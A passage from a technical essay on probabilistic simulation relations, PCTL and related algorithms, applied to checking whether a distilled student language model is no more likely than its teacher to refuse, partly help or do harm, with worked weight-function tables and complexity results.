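The third setting doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of any outcome or pair of outcomes, so the two models satisfy the same PCTL formulas if nothing happens afterwards. But the teacher can't match the third setting, even by mixing its own two. A probability of 0.4 for outcome 1 requires an equal mixture, which gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.3.

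This strictness is useful if the process continues. Song and colleagues extend the example so that outcome 1 persists for another step with probability 0.6, outcome 3 persists with probability 0.5, and outcome 2 never persists. The probability of being in outcome 1 or 3 after both the first and second steps is then 0.38, 0.35 and 0.39 under the first, second and third settings respectively. The teacher therefore satisfies the condition "at most 0.38", but the student does not. PCTL cannot express this condition, but a richer logic called PCTL* can, because it allows several conditions on the same run.

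A test like those in the previous section can detect the same difference by tossing a coin after the outcome and succeeding with probability 0.6 after outcome 1, 0 after outcome 2 and 0.5 after outcome 3. Simulation is thus stricter than PCTL requires, but no stricter than it must be to cover every test. Song and colleagues define new simulation relations that match these logics exactly, which suit developers who care only about formulas in one of them. Chadha and Viswanathan mention that the match can also be restored by giving each open choice its own label and letting formulas refer to it.

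### Why inclusion turns into equivalence

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. The teacher refuses with probability 0.90, gives partial help with probability 0.08 and gives harmful help with probability 0.02. The student's probabilities are 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. Most people would call the student safer. But if each kind of reply has its own label, the teacher does not simulate the student, because the student, like student D in the opening section, gives one kind of reply (here a refusal) more often than the teacher does. The student does not simulate the teacher either, because it gives partial help less often.

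The same thing happens with any two Markov chains that never halt, provided related states must have equal labels. These are the conditions in Katoen and colleagues' theorem. Suppose R is a simulation and s R t, where s is a student state and t a teacher state. Let μ and ν be their distributions over next states. The weight function that matches μ and ν can be written as a table Δ in which row u sums to μ(u), column v sums to ν(v), and an entry Δ(u, v) is positive only where u R v.

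Swapping the rows and columns gives Δ′(v, u) = Δ(u, v). Δ′ has row totals ν and column totals μ, so it is a weight function for the two distributions in reverse order. Its entries are positive only for pairs in the reversed relation R⁻¹. Equality of labels doesn't depend on order, so R⁻¹ is also a simulation, and the student simulates the teacher. Under the definition in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011), a relation that is a simulation in both directions is a bisimulation, so the two models behave alike.

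Specialists accept this. Zhang's *Decision Algorithms for Probabilistic Simulations* (2009) uses the same swap to prove a lemma about symmetric relations. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) defines bisimulation by equal labels and a coupling whose pairs all lie in R. This is Katoen and colleagues' definition of simulation, with the added requirement that R be an equivalence relation. When comparing a student with its teacher, however, the result defeats the purpose of a one-way check, which was to allow improvements.

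The safe formulas have the same problem. The teacher satisfies [X refuse]≥0.90, which seems a sensible requirement. It also satisfies [X ¬refuse]≥0.10, meaning that the probability that the next reply is not a refusal is at least 0.10. This is also a safety property in the technical sense, because a tree of depth one is enough to refute it. Together the two formulas require the student to refuse with probability exactly 0.90, so a student that refuses more often violates the second formula, even though no safety team would ask for it.

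Leaving the customer's messages unspecified does not help. If both models accept the same messages and each message leads to only one distribution in each model, the swap works for each message separately.

Comparing transcripts instead of states does not help either, because trace inclusion becomes trace equivalence. Each model's probabilities for all transcripts of a given length add up to 1, so if no transcript is more likely from the student than from the teacher, none can be less likely. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) therefore treats trace refinement between two Markov chains as the same problem as trace equivalence.

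### A student that may halt

Letting the student halt is one way to make the comparison one-directional. Zhang and colleagues allow the probabilities out of a state to add up to less than 1 and assign the rest to an extra halted state, written ⊥. A weight function may then pair the student's ⊥ with any teacher state, but the teacher's ⊥ only with the student's ⊥.

In an example from Zhang's thesis, one process moves to u₁ with probability 1/4 and to v₁ with probability 1/2, and halts (⊥) with probability 1/4. The other moves to u₂ with probability 1/3 and to v₂ and v₃ with probability 1/4 each, and halts with probability 1/6. The state u₁ may be paired with u₂, and v₁ with either v₂ or v₃. The weight function splits the first process's halting probability of 1/4, pairing 1/12 with u₂ and 1/6 with the second process's halting. Reversing these pairings does not show simulation in the other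 direction, because it would pair the active state u₂ with ⊥.

Student B in the opening section passes in the same way, because its silence can be paired with replies from the teacher. But the student with probabilities 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 for the dangerous request still fails, because its extra refusals are replies, not halts.

Halting also changes which formulas the student inherits. A teacher that refuses with probability at least 0.90 may simulate a student that stops, so the student need not satisfy that lower bound. Chadha and Viswanathan, who allow halting, include only upper bounds on probabilities in their safe fragment. The student does inherit upper bounds such as "harm has probability at most 0.02", the kind of guarantee developers mostly want.

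Weak simulation, one relation that also ignores silent steps, preserves a certain class of liveness formulas in general only for chains without divergence. Baier and colleagues had published a proof that it preserves this class, but *Revisiting Weak Simulation for Substochastic Markov Chains*, by Jansen, Song and Zhang, shows that the result fails for some chains that may halt. The objection concerns this particular definition, and Deng and colleagues' relation in the previous section handles silent steps differently.

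### A teacher with open choices

A language model's decoding settings affect how it chooses the next token. Temperature, the best known, controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over likely and unlikely tokens. If the description of the teacher leaves the setting open, the student may match any setting or, as in the previous section, a weighted average of several. Zhang and colleagues report that simulation preserves the same safe formulas whether or not it allows these averages.

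Invented figures for the dangerous request show how much freedom this gives:

| Teacher's setting | Refuses | Partly helps | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Low temperature | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Low temperature with a filter | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With only the first two settings, the teacher can't match the student's probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, because the only average of those settings with the right refusal rate has a 0.015 probability of harm. With all three settings it can, since this student's probabilities are exactly the average of the three rows. The match holds in only one direction, because a student with a single fixed distribution can't match all three of the teacher's settings.

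The student inherits a guarantee about the teacher only if the guarantee holds at every setting. In this table the teacher's highest probability of harm is 0.02, so the student inherits that bound, even if the bank always uses the filter. If the developer adds a high-temperature setting with a 0.05 probability of harm, more students pass the check, but the inherited bound rises to 0.05. The evidence about the teacher must also cover all the settings, because safety tests at the standard setting give no assurance about a student that behaves like the teacher at another one.

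Trace refinement compares the transcripts of student and teacher without matching their states. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that it is undecidable when the teacher has open choices, even if the student is a Markov chain. If only the student has open choices, the problem is decidable in polynomial time, but then the student must match a fixed teacher and gains no freedom. Simulation rejects some students that trace refinement would accept, but a computer can check it for finite processes.

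### A specification with probability intervals

A developer can also compare the student with a written specification instead of the teacher. *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) proposed specifications that look like processes but carry a set of allowed probabilities on each transition. Its definition of when a process satisfies a specification generalises bisimulation. A specification whose sets are intervals is usually called an interval Markov chain. Later theories added ways to combine specifications, so engineers can check parts of a system separately.

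For the dangerous request, a specification might allow these probabilities:

- at least 0.90 for a refusal
- at most 0.10 for partial help
- at most 0.02 for harm

The teacher satisfies the specification, and so does the student with probabilities 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. The specification amounts to a process with open choices, because every distribution it permits is a mixture of four extreme distributions, one of which is the teacher's.

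In Zhang and colleagues' general account, a model satisfies a specification if the specification, written as a process, simulates the model. They argue that logical formulas are often awkward for specifying probabilistic systems, and cite wireless network protocols whose central mechanism amounts to choosing among dice with different numbers of sides.

However, the teacher's test results no longer transfer automatically. A specification usually permits things that the teacher never does, so its worst case has to be worked out separately. If the intervals above apply to each of ten requests in a conversation, the specification allows harm with probability up to about 0.18, as with the ten password resets in the opening section. This holds even if the real teacher could do harm on only one of the ten requests. Tighter intervals for each kind of request would lower this figure, but the developer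 would have to write and justify each one.

### Labels ordered by harm

In the original example, the student failed because the definition treats a refusal and a harmful reply as different without ranking them. If we rank the labels from least to most harmful as refusal, partial help and harm, we can require each teacher state to be at least as harmful as the student state paired with it. This requirement is asymmetric because it lets the student be less harmful than the teacher but not more harmful.

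The idea has a precedent in Chadha and Viswanathan's paper. They note that simulation could require the first state's labels to be a subset of the second state's, rather than equal to them, if the safe formulas change accordingly. We can express the ranking this way by giving a refusal no label, partial help the label *assists*, and harm both *assists* and *harms*.

The teacher with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 now simulates the student with 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. The following table is a weight function:

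| Student ↓ / Teacher → | Refuses | Partly helps | Does harm | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Partly helps | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Does harm | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Teacher's total | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |

The entries below the diagonal are zero, so no student reply is paired with a less harmful teacher reply. Swapping the rows and columns would put 0.03 and 0.01 below the diagonal, so the student does not simulate the teacher.

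Another student refuses with probability 0.96, partly helps with probability 0.01 and does harm with probability 0.03. It fails the check because the bottom row of its table would have to place 0.03 in the "does harm" column, where the teacher's total is 0.02. It would still score well on a benchmark that counts refusals, since it refuses more often than the teacher and gives any help at all less than half as often.

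With a ranking like this one, a weight function exists exactly when, for each level, the student's probability of a reply at that level or above does not exceed the teacher's. The first student meets this condition because 0.01 ≤ 0.02 for harm and 0.07 ≤ 0.10 for help of any kind. The second fails it for harm. Chadha and Viswanathan define simulation by comparing the probabilities of sets of states in this way, and cite proofs that their definition is equivalent to the one with weight functions.

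In this one-turn example, the students that pass are exactly those that satisfy the interval specification above, but the limits now come from the teacher. In a longer conversation, each teacher state has its own limits, so nobody has to choose intervals for every kind of request. Student D from the opening section failed only because it was correct more often than its teacher. It also passes if we rank correct replies lowest, wrong but harmless ones next, and harmful ones highest.

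### Proof that the student does no more harm

A weight function covers only one reply. To get a guarantee about a whole conversation, let Hₙ(s) be the probability that the student, starting from s, reaches a harmful state within n steps, and let Kₙ(t) be the corresponding probability for the teacher starting from t. We want to show that Hₙ(s) ≤ Kₙ(t) whenever s R t.

For n = 0, the probability is 1 if the model is already in a harmful state and 0 if it isn't. If s is harmful, then t must be harmful too, so H₀(s) ≤ K₀(t).

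Now suppose that the inequality holds for n steps. If t is harmful, Kₙ₊₁(t) is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise neither state is harmful and both models take a step. With μ, ν and Δ as before,

Hₙ₊₁(s) = Σ μ(u)·Hₙ(u) = Σ Δ(u, v)·Hₙ(u) ≤ Σ Δ(u, v)·Kₙ(v) = Σ ν(v)·Kₙ(v) = Kₙ₊₁(t).

The second and fourth steps use the row and column totals of Δ. The inequality uses the assumption for n steps, which applies because Δ is positive only on related pairs. By induction, the result holds for every n. As n grows, each side approaches that model's probability of ever reaching harm, so the student's probability is at most the teacher's. The same argument works for any other level of the ranking, such as "at least partial help".

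If customers choose their messages freely, Hₙ and Kₙ become the highest probabilities that any customer can achieve, and each pair of states needs a weight function for every message. The proof then takes a maximum over messages at each step. It shows that the best attack on the student succeeds no more often than the best attack on the teacher. The same holds for any fixed script of messages. But an attacker who adapts to the replies may send the two models different messages, so a particular adaptive strategy could succeed more often against the student than against the teacher. Some other strategy would then succeed against the teacher at least as often as that one does against the student.

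Each pair in the table must meet the requirement however the conversation continues. The table pairs 0.03 of the student's refusals with partial help from the teacher. If the customer then asks again, the student must be no more likely to do harm after refusing than the teacher is after partly helping. A student that refuses the first request but gives in to the second could fail this requirement, as a two-turn version of the example in the next section shows.

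### What the ranking leaves out

With ranked labels, the student inherits upper bounds on the probability of replies at or above a given level, but not every bound on a single level. For example, the teacher partly helps with probability at most 0.08, but a student that refuses with probability 0.90, partly helps with probability 0.10 and never does harm still passes the check. This seems acceptable if partial help is better than harm.

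The developer has to judge how to rank the labels, because no proof can supply the ranking. They may not want to say whether a leaked account number is worse than dangerous medical advice. They can leave the two unranked, since the proof doesn't assume that every pair of labels is comparable. The student then may not do either more often than the teacher, so it cannot make up for extra leaks by giving dangerous advice less often. If refusals are always at the bottom of the ranking, a student that refuses everything passes, so checking duties still requires failure simulation or something like it.

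Other properties are not guaranteed to pass to the student because they compare several runs. Suppose the assistant's instructions include whether the bank plans to close a branch, which customers must not find out. The teacher responds to the dangerous request with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in either case. The student has the same probabilities if the branch is staying open, but 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 if it is closing. It passes the harm-ordered check in both cases, yet a customer who repeats the request in enough fresh conversations can tell from how often the student refuses whether the branch is closing.

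A similar gap appears when the teacher's behaviour leaves a choice open. If the teacher may use either of two greetings, it simulates a student that uses one when the branch is closing and the other when it isn't, even though that student's greeting reveals whether the branch is closing. Equal treatment of customers, like secrecy, depends on how responses compare across cases, so a student could refuse legitimate requests from one group more often than from another and still stay within the teacher's limits for both.

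An exact copy of the teacher would have kept the secret and treated the groups alike, but a student that is allowed to improve on the teacher can lose these properties. Fijalkow and colleagues note that properties such as anonymity are hard to state in temporal logic, so researchers express them as equivalences between processes instead. A developer could test for such an equivalence using only the student, by fixing the customer's messages and comparing how the student behaves when it knows the branch is closing and when it knows the branch is staying open. With the messages fixed, the student is a Markov chain in each case, and if both chains are finite, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether their transcripts have the same probabilities.

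## How is simulation checked, and what does it cost?

A program can check whether one finite process simulates another by listing every pair of states that might be related and repeatedly deleting pairs that fail the simulation condition. This takes polynomial time, but the check can reject a student that is less likely than its teacher to do harm.

### Starting with every pair and deleting failures

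Zhang and colleagues build on a basic algorithm by Christel Baier and co-authors. Applied to a student and its teacher, it has four steps:

1. List every pair of a student state and a teacher state with compatible labels. In the standard definition this means equal labels. With harm-ordered labels, the teacher's label must be at least as harmful as the student's.
2. For each pair, look for a weight function between the two distributions over next states that uses only pairs still on the list.
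3. Delete the pairs that have no such weight function.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2, because other pairs may have relied on the deleted ones. Otherwise stop.

The teacher simulates the student if the pair of start states is still on the list at the end. Ordering the labels by harm changes only step 1. Zhang and colleagues make a similar change for processes that run in continuous time, where the simulating state must also be at least as fast as the other. They apply this condition when making the initial list and keep the later steps the same.

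Step 2 is a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most liquid a network of pipes can carry. A pipe runs from a source to each of the student's next states, and another runs from each of the teacher's next states to a drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to its state's probability. A pipe of unlimited capacity joins the two states in each pair still on the list. A weight function exists exactly when the network can carry a flow of 1, and its entries are then the amounts flowing between paired states. If the maximum flow is below 1, some set of the student's next states has a higher total probability than all the teacher's next states paired with any of them, and the largest such excess equals the shortfall in the flow.

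The loop ends because there are finitely many pairs and every pass except the last deletes at least one. When it ends, every remaining pair passes the test against the list itself, so the list is a simulation. The algorithm never deletes a pair that belongs to some simulation, because the weight function for that pair uses only pairs from the same simulation, and those are all still on the list. The result is therefore the largest simulation, and if the pair of start states is missing from it, no simulation relates them.

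### A safer student that fails

This example adds a second turn to the one-turn example from the previous section. In the first turn, the teacher refuses, partly helps or does harm with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student with probabilities 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. If the model partly helps, the customer presses for more. The teacher then does harm with probability 0.20 and the student with probability 0.30, and otherwise they refuse. A model that refuses or does harm stays in that state. The labels are ordered by harm, and the start states have their own label, which leaves seven compatible pairs.

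| Student state | Teacher state | Maximum flow in pass 1 | Maximum flow in pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 1 | 0.95 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | Partly helps | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | Does harm | 1 | 1 |
| Partly helps | Partly helps | 0.90 | deleted |
| Partly helps | Does harm | 1 | 1 |
| Does harm | Does harm | 1 | 1 |

In the first pass, the two partial-help states fail. The student moves to harm with probability 0.30, but its harm state can only be matched with the teacher's harm state, which has probability 0.20. The start states pass with the same weight function as in the one-turn example.

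That weight function paired 0.05 of the student's partial help with the teacher's partial help, but the second pass no longer allows that pairing. The student's partial help and harm have a total probability of 0.07, and they can now be paired only with the teacher's harm state, which has probability 0.02. The flow falls short by 0.05, so the algorithm deletes the start pair and rejects the student, and a third pass deletes nothing more.

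Yet the student's total probability of harm is lower, at 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.028, compared with 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.036 for the teacher. Its probability of doing harm is 0.010 lower at the first turn and only 0.002 higher at the second. The algorithm cannot offset the increase against the decrease, because it requires each pair of states to match from that point on, regardless of how the conversation reached them.

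The rejection reflects a real difference between the models. The first reply can lead to a state from which the next state is harmful with probability at least 0.30. The probability of this is 0.02 for the teacher, where only the harm state qualifies, and 0.07 for the student, where the partial-help state also qualifies. A developer who wanted to bound this probability would be right to reject the student, but the rejection is a false alarm for a developer who cares only about the total probability of harm.

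In other cases a failed check is a correct warning about total harm. Suppose the student's partial-help state is exactly as risky as the teacher's, but customers can ask again after a refusal. The student then does harm with probability 0.05, and the teacher never does. Although the student refuses more often at first, it rightly fails the check, because its total probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.0685.

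A failed check therefore doesn't prove that the student is less safe. For finite processes, a developer can then compute the most important probabilities for both models, as in the sums above. But the developer has to do this separately for each property, whereas a successful check settles a whole class of properties at once.

### Running time

The time needed to check simulation depends on n, the number of states in the two models together, and m, the number of transitions. In a Markov chain, each possible next state of a state counts as one transition. The table shows how running times grow for Markov chains, according to Zhang and colleagues. The last column uses n = 1,000 and m = 10,000 and ignores constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

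| Comparison | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, basic algorithm | n⁷/log n | 10²⁰ |
| Simulation, improved algorithm | m²n | 10¹¹ |
| Weak simulation | m²n³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Bisimulation | m log n | 10⁵ |

The basic algorithm is slow because it may have to solve about n⁴ flow problems, each taking time of order n³/log n. There are up to n² pairs, and in the worst case each pass deletes only one, so the algorithm may make about n² passes over them.

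Zhang and colleagues noticed that the flow network for a given pair of states can only lose edges between passes, and often loses none. Their algorithm therefore stores each flow and repairs it when an edge disappears. In one of their examples, a state leads to u₁ and u₂ with probability ½ each, and the state that may simulate it leads to u₃ and u₄ with probability ½ each. The first flow matches u₁ with u₃ and u₂ with u₄. When the algorithm deletes the pair (u₂, u₄), it matches u₂ with u₃ instead and moves the flow from u₁ to u₄. The total flow is still 1, so the original pair of states stays in the relation.

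Solving all the flow problems for one pair then takes about as long as solving a single one did before. The total time is of order m²n, and memory use rises from n² to m². If no state has more than a fixed number of next states, both time and memory grow only as n². If every state can lead to every other, m is n² and the time grows as n⁵.

Bisimulation is much faster to check than simulation, and sometimes it gives the same answer. As the previous section showed, the two are equivalent for Markov chains that never halt if the labels must be equal, so a developer can use the faster algorithm in that case. The slower simulation check is worth running if the student may halt, if the labels have an order, or if the teacher has open choices.

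With open choices, the running time is still of order m²n, as long as the teacher must match each of the student's distributions with a single one of its own. Here m also changes meaning, and now counts the possible next states in all the distributions, plus one for each distribution. The algorithm keeps a list of candidates among the teacher's distributions and permanently discards any that fail, since deleting pipes can never increase a flow.

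If the teacher may mix its settings, there are infinitely many candidates, too many to try one by one. Zhang and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the weight of each setting and the entries of the weight function. For the three decoding settings in the previous section, the program would give each a weight of ⅓. In the worst case, the whole check requires solving of the order of n²m such programs, each with up to about n² constraints, which is still polynomial.

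A more permissive relation can be harder to check. *A-priori simulation* lets the teacher use a different distribution for each set of outcomes. It would accept the student in the previous section whose third setting the teacher could not match, because for each set of outcomes, one of the teacher's two settings gives at least as high a probability. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (2011) proves that deciding a-priori simulation is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

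Weak simulation, which ignores silent steps, is harder to check because the algorithm must also determine which steps to ignore. It may have to treat a next state as, for example, one third visible and two thirds silent, and there are infinitely many possible splits. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem to finding the ratio between the two models' probabilities of taking a visible step. For a given ratio, the test is again a flow problem, and only finitely many ratios need testing. This takes time of order m²n³, a bound that applies only to Markov chains.

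### Pairing one state with a mixture of states

The relation from Deng and colleagues avoids the false alarm in the two-turn example by pairing a student state with a distribution over teacher states. We keep the harm ordering by requiring every teacher state in the distribution to be at least as harmful as the student's state. We can then pair the student's partial-help state with a mixture of ⅛ harm and ⅞ partial help.

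From this mixture, the teacher's next state is harm with probability ⅛ + ⅞ × 0.20 = 0.30 and refusal with probability ⅞ × 0.80 = 0.70. These are exactly the student's probabilities. The first turn must also work out:

| Student's first reply | Teacher refuses | Teacher partly helps | Teacher does harm | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9000 | 0.0275 | 0.0025 | 0.93 |
| Partly helps | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0075 | 0.06 |
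| Does harm | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Teacher's total | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |

The middle row is the mixture, since 0.0075 is one eighth of 0.06. The student's refusals are final, so we can pair them with any teacher state. The relation therefore holds, and the proof in the previous section still works if we average the teacher's probability of harm over each mixture. The mixture lets the teacher's extra harm at the first turn offset the student's extra risk at the second.

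The student can still be more likely than the teacher to reach harm by a particular path. The probability of partial help followed by harm is 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 for the student and 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 for the teacher. The relation permits this because it compares the total probability of harm across all paths.

Mixtures do not remove every false alarm either. Suppose the student does harm at the second turn with probability 0.40. Its total probability of harm is 0.034, still below the teacher's 0.036. The teacher does harm at the first turn with probability 0.02, and matching the student's first-turn harm uses up 0.01 of that, so at most one sixth of the mixture can be harm. The teacher's next state is then harm with probability at most ⅓, less than the 0.40 required, so the check fails.

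It is less clear how much computation it takes to check this relation. McIver, Rabehaja and Struth remark in *Probabilistic Concurrent Kleene Algebra* (2013) that the relation is decidable for finite automata, but that nobody knew whether an efficient procedure exists. The difficulty is that a student state can have infinitely many mixtures as possible partners. Silent steps are probably not the main obstacle, since *Deciding Probabilistic Automata Weak Bisimulation in Polynomial Time* (2012) handles them efficiently for a relation between states.

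McIver and colleagues do not prove their remark, and it can be true only of processes without loops. This follows from an older result about *probabilistic automata*, which are finite machines that read a word one letter at a time, move randomly between states, and accept the word if they end in certain states. The universality problem is to decide whether a given automaton accepts every word with probability at least ½. Fijalkow and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly for every automaton.

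We can turn any such automaton into a teacher. The customer may send the messages *a* and *b* as often as they like, and the teacher changes state as the automaton would. When the customer sends *finish*, the teacher outputs "yes" if the automaton would accept, and otherwise it stops. The student ignores *a* and *b*, and after *finish* it outputs "yes" with probability ½ and otherwise stops.

The teacher simulates this student exactly when the teacher outputs "yes" with probability at least ½ after every sequence of messages, which means that the automaton accepts every word with probability at least ½. A program that could always decide the relation would therefore solve the universality problem, which no program can do. Although the student has a single waiting state, the relation must pair that state with the teacher's distribution after every possible sequence, and there may be infinitely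 many such distributions.

*Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019) notes that the universality problem remains undecidable even when the only loops lead from a state straight back to itself, and even when there are only two letters. Whether it is decidable with a single letter was still open in 2019. That case is at least as hard as the positivity problem, a question about number sequences that had by then been open for decades.

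The relation is decidable if there are no loops, as in a conversation with a fixed maximum length and finitely many possible messages. We can write out every possible course of the student's conversation as a tree, with an unknown mixture of teacher states at each node. The conditions on these mixtures are all linear, so a single linear program can determine whether the relation holds. But each extra turn multiplies the size of the tree by the number of possible messages and replies.

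### Comparing transcripts instead

Comparing the two models' transcripts also avoids the false alarms caused by pairing states. Whether a program can do this depends on whether the comparison is an equality or an inequality.

Deciding whether two Markov chains give every transcript the same probability takes polynomial time. Fijalkow and colleagues trace the method to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's work on weighted automata. Suppose the student and teacher have n states in total. Each transcript then gives a list of n numbers, one for each state, which is the probability that the state's model produces the transcript and ends in that state. The models agree on the transcript if the student's numbers and the teacher's have the same sum. There are infinitely many lists, but each has only n entries, so at most n of them are linearly independent and the rest are weighted sums of those. If the models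 agree on the transcripts that give the independent lists, they agree on every transcript.

This shortcut fails for inequalities. Some weights in the sums may be negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. So even if the student's probability is at most the teacher's for all the independent transcripts, it may be higher for others.

A developer often wants the inequality to hold, meaning that for every script of customer messages, the student is at most as likely as the teacher to end in harm. If we treat the messages as letters and harm as acceptance, the student and teacher are probabilistic automata, and checking the inequality is the inclusion problem for such automata. Fijalkow and colleagues report that this problem is undecidable, even for automata with a fixed number of states.

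Trace refinement is decidable in polynomial time if the teacher is a Markov chain but undecidable if the teacher has open choices. The proof of undecidability uses the universality problem again. To reproduce the student's transcripts, the teacher may have to base its open choices on everything that has happened so far, which can require unlimited memory. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable if the choices in both models may depend only on the current state. Its complexity then lies between NP and PSPACE, and nobody has a general polynomial-time method for either class.

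The polynomial-time result for teachers without open choices relies on a bisimulation between whole distributions. *Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2014) gave algorithms for such a relation but left its exact complexity open for finite processes. Fijalkow and colleagues later showed that their version is in coNP in general and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for when one process is a Markov chain. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) proves that, for probabilistic automata without further choices, its distribution bisimulation is the same as equality of acceptance probabilities. So a two-sided comparison of distributions can be tractable even though the one-sided comparison is undecidable.

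Simulation between states is tractable because the algorithm checks at most n² pairs of states and only one step from each, without examining transcripts or mixtures. If every step matches and leads to pairs that also match, the check covers conversations of any length. But a student can reach the same state by many routes, and the algorithm must match that state to a teacher state that works for all of them. It therefore rejects some students whose excess risk in one state is harmless because they seldom reach that state, or because the teacher has already done more harm by then.

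### One weighting for each student state

*Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (Urabe and Hasuo, 2018) offers a compromise in which a simulation is a matrix of non-negative numbers. In one form, each row belongs to a student state and contains a weight for every teacher state. Because each student state has a single fixed weighting, there are only finitely many unknowns. The conditions on them are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find a suitable matrix or show that none exists.

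If such a matrix exists, inclusion holds, meaning that no word has a higher weight in the first process than in the second. Urabe and Hasuo mention safety as an application, where the words represent bad behaviour.

In the two-turn example, we can let the only letter mean "one more turn" and count a word as accepted if the model has done harm by then. X is the matrix, S is the student's transition probabilities and T is the teacher's. The main condition is SX ≤ XT. Taking a student step and then translating it into teacher states must give no more weight to any state than translating first and then taking a teacher step. The student's start state must also translate into no more than the teacher's start state, and each harmful student state must have a weight of at least 1 on harmful teacher states. Applying the main condition once per turn gives the bound on harm for conversations of any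 length.

The row for partial help can again be ⅛ harm and ⅞ partial help. The matrix check also accepts the riskier student, whose probability of harm at the second turn is 0.40, although the relation with mixtures rejected it. For this student, the row for partial help can have weights of 1/6 on harm and 7/6 on partial help, because 1/6 + 7/6 × 0.20 = 0.40. The weights can add up to more than 1 because the conditions are inequalities. The first turn still meets those conditions, since 0.06 × 7/6 = 0.07 is below the teacher's 0.08 for partial help, and 0.01 + 0.06 × 1/6 = 0.02 equals the teacher's probability of harm. The matrix check is more permissive because it covers only harm, so it does not give the broader guarantees of simulation.

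The method can still fail when inclusion holds. Inclusion is undecidable, so any method that always finishes must sometimes fail this way. Urabe and Hasuo reduce the number of failures by transforming the two processes before the search, a step they call *partial execution*. The transformed processes can have a matrix even when the originals have none. A developer who gets no answer can transform the processes again and repeat the search, but may never get one.

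### Checking a relation that somebody else has found

The algorithm at the start of this section searches for a simulation. If a developer already has one, an auditor can check it more easily. Zhang and colleagues point out that a relation is a simulation exactly when every pair in it passes one test against the relation itself. The auditor therefore needs only one pass, with at most n² flow problems instead of n⁴.

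The developer can make the auditor's job easier still by supplying the weight functions. The auditor then only has to check that the rows and columns have the right totals and that every positive entry belongs to a pair in the relation. For Markov chains, all the weight functions together have at most m² entries. The relation doesn't have to be the largest one and can leave out any pair that no weight function uses.

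The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the method that produced the relation. An error in a complicated search program cannot make the auditor accept a false simulation, as long as the simple checking program and both models' transition probabilities are correct.

People can also find relations by reasoning instead of searching. McIver and colleagues study a vending machine that gets stuck with probability 0.2 each time it should serve tea, and a user who kicks it when this happens. Their specification allows bad behaviour with probability 0.04, the chance of getting stuck twice in a row, and otherwise requires tea after at most one kick. The random choice in the specification happens at the start, while those in the machine happen as it runs, so some machine states must be paired with a mixture of specification states. They use algebraic laws to prove that the specification simulates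 the machine, and suggest that proof assistants could take over such work. They conclude that the user needs at most one kick with probability at least 0.96.

For relations with mixtures, the gap between finding and checking is wider. If the developer supplies a finite list of states and mixtures, linear programming can test each entry. The two-turn example needs only a few entries. But some students that satisfy the relation have no finite certificate of any kind that a program could verify. If every such student had one, a program could decide the universality problem by searching in parallel for a certificate and for a word that the automaton accepts with probability below ½. One of the searches would always succeed, which contradicts the problem's undecidability.

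## What can be guaranteed when the match is only approximate?

Every check in the previous section compares probabilities exactly. If the teacher does harm with probability 0.02 and the student with probability 0.020001, the flow falls short by 0.000001 and the algorithm deletes the pair. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, and therefore nearly every probability, so a quantised student would almost never pass. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues raised the same objection to bisimulation in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* (1999). Engineers often estimate probabilities from field data, so an equivalence that a slight change can destroy is of little use. Desharnais and colleagues proposed measuring how far apart two processes are instead of asking whether they are equal.

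### A tolerance at each step

Approximate simulation forgives a mismatch of up to ε at every step. In *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, R is an ε-simulation if it meets this condition: whenever s R t and the student can step from s to a distribution μ, the teacher can take a step with the same label from t to a distribution ν such that, for every set E of student states,

μ(E) ≤ ν(R(E)) + ε.

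Here R(E) is the set of teacher states that R pairs with at least one state in E. When ε = 0, this is ordinary simulation. The flow network now has to carry 1 − ε instead of 1, and the running time stays polynomial, even with open choices. Swapping rows and columns still works, so the check is again one-way only if the labels are ordered or the student may halt.

The two-turn student from the previous section passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with any smaller one. At 0.05, the algorithm still deletes the pair of partial-help states, whose flow is 0.90, but it keeps the start pair, whose flow then drops to 0.95.

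To see what the tolerance guarantees, we can adapt the earlier proof about harm. Let eₙ be the largest amount by which the student's probability of harm within n steps exceeds the teacher's, over all pairs in R. At the start e₀ = 0. At each step the weight function matches at least 1 − ε of the probability, and on that part the excess is at most eₙ. On the unmatched part it is at most 1. So

eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ε)·eₙ + ε, which gives eₙ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

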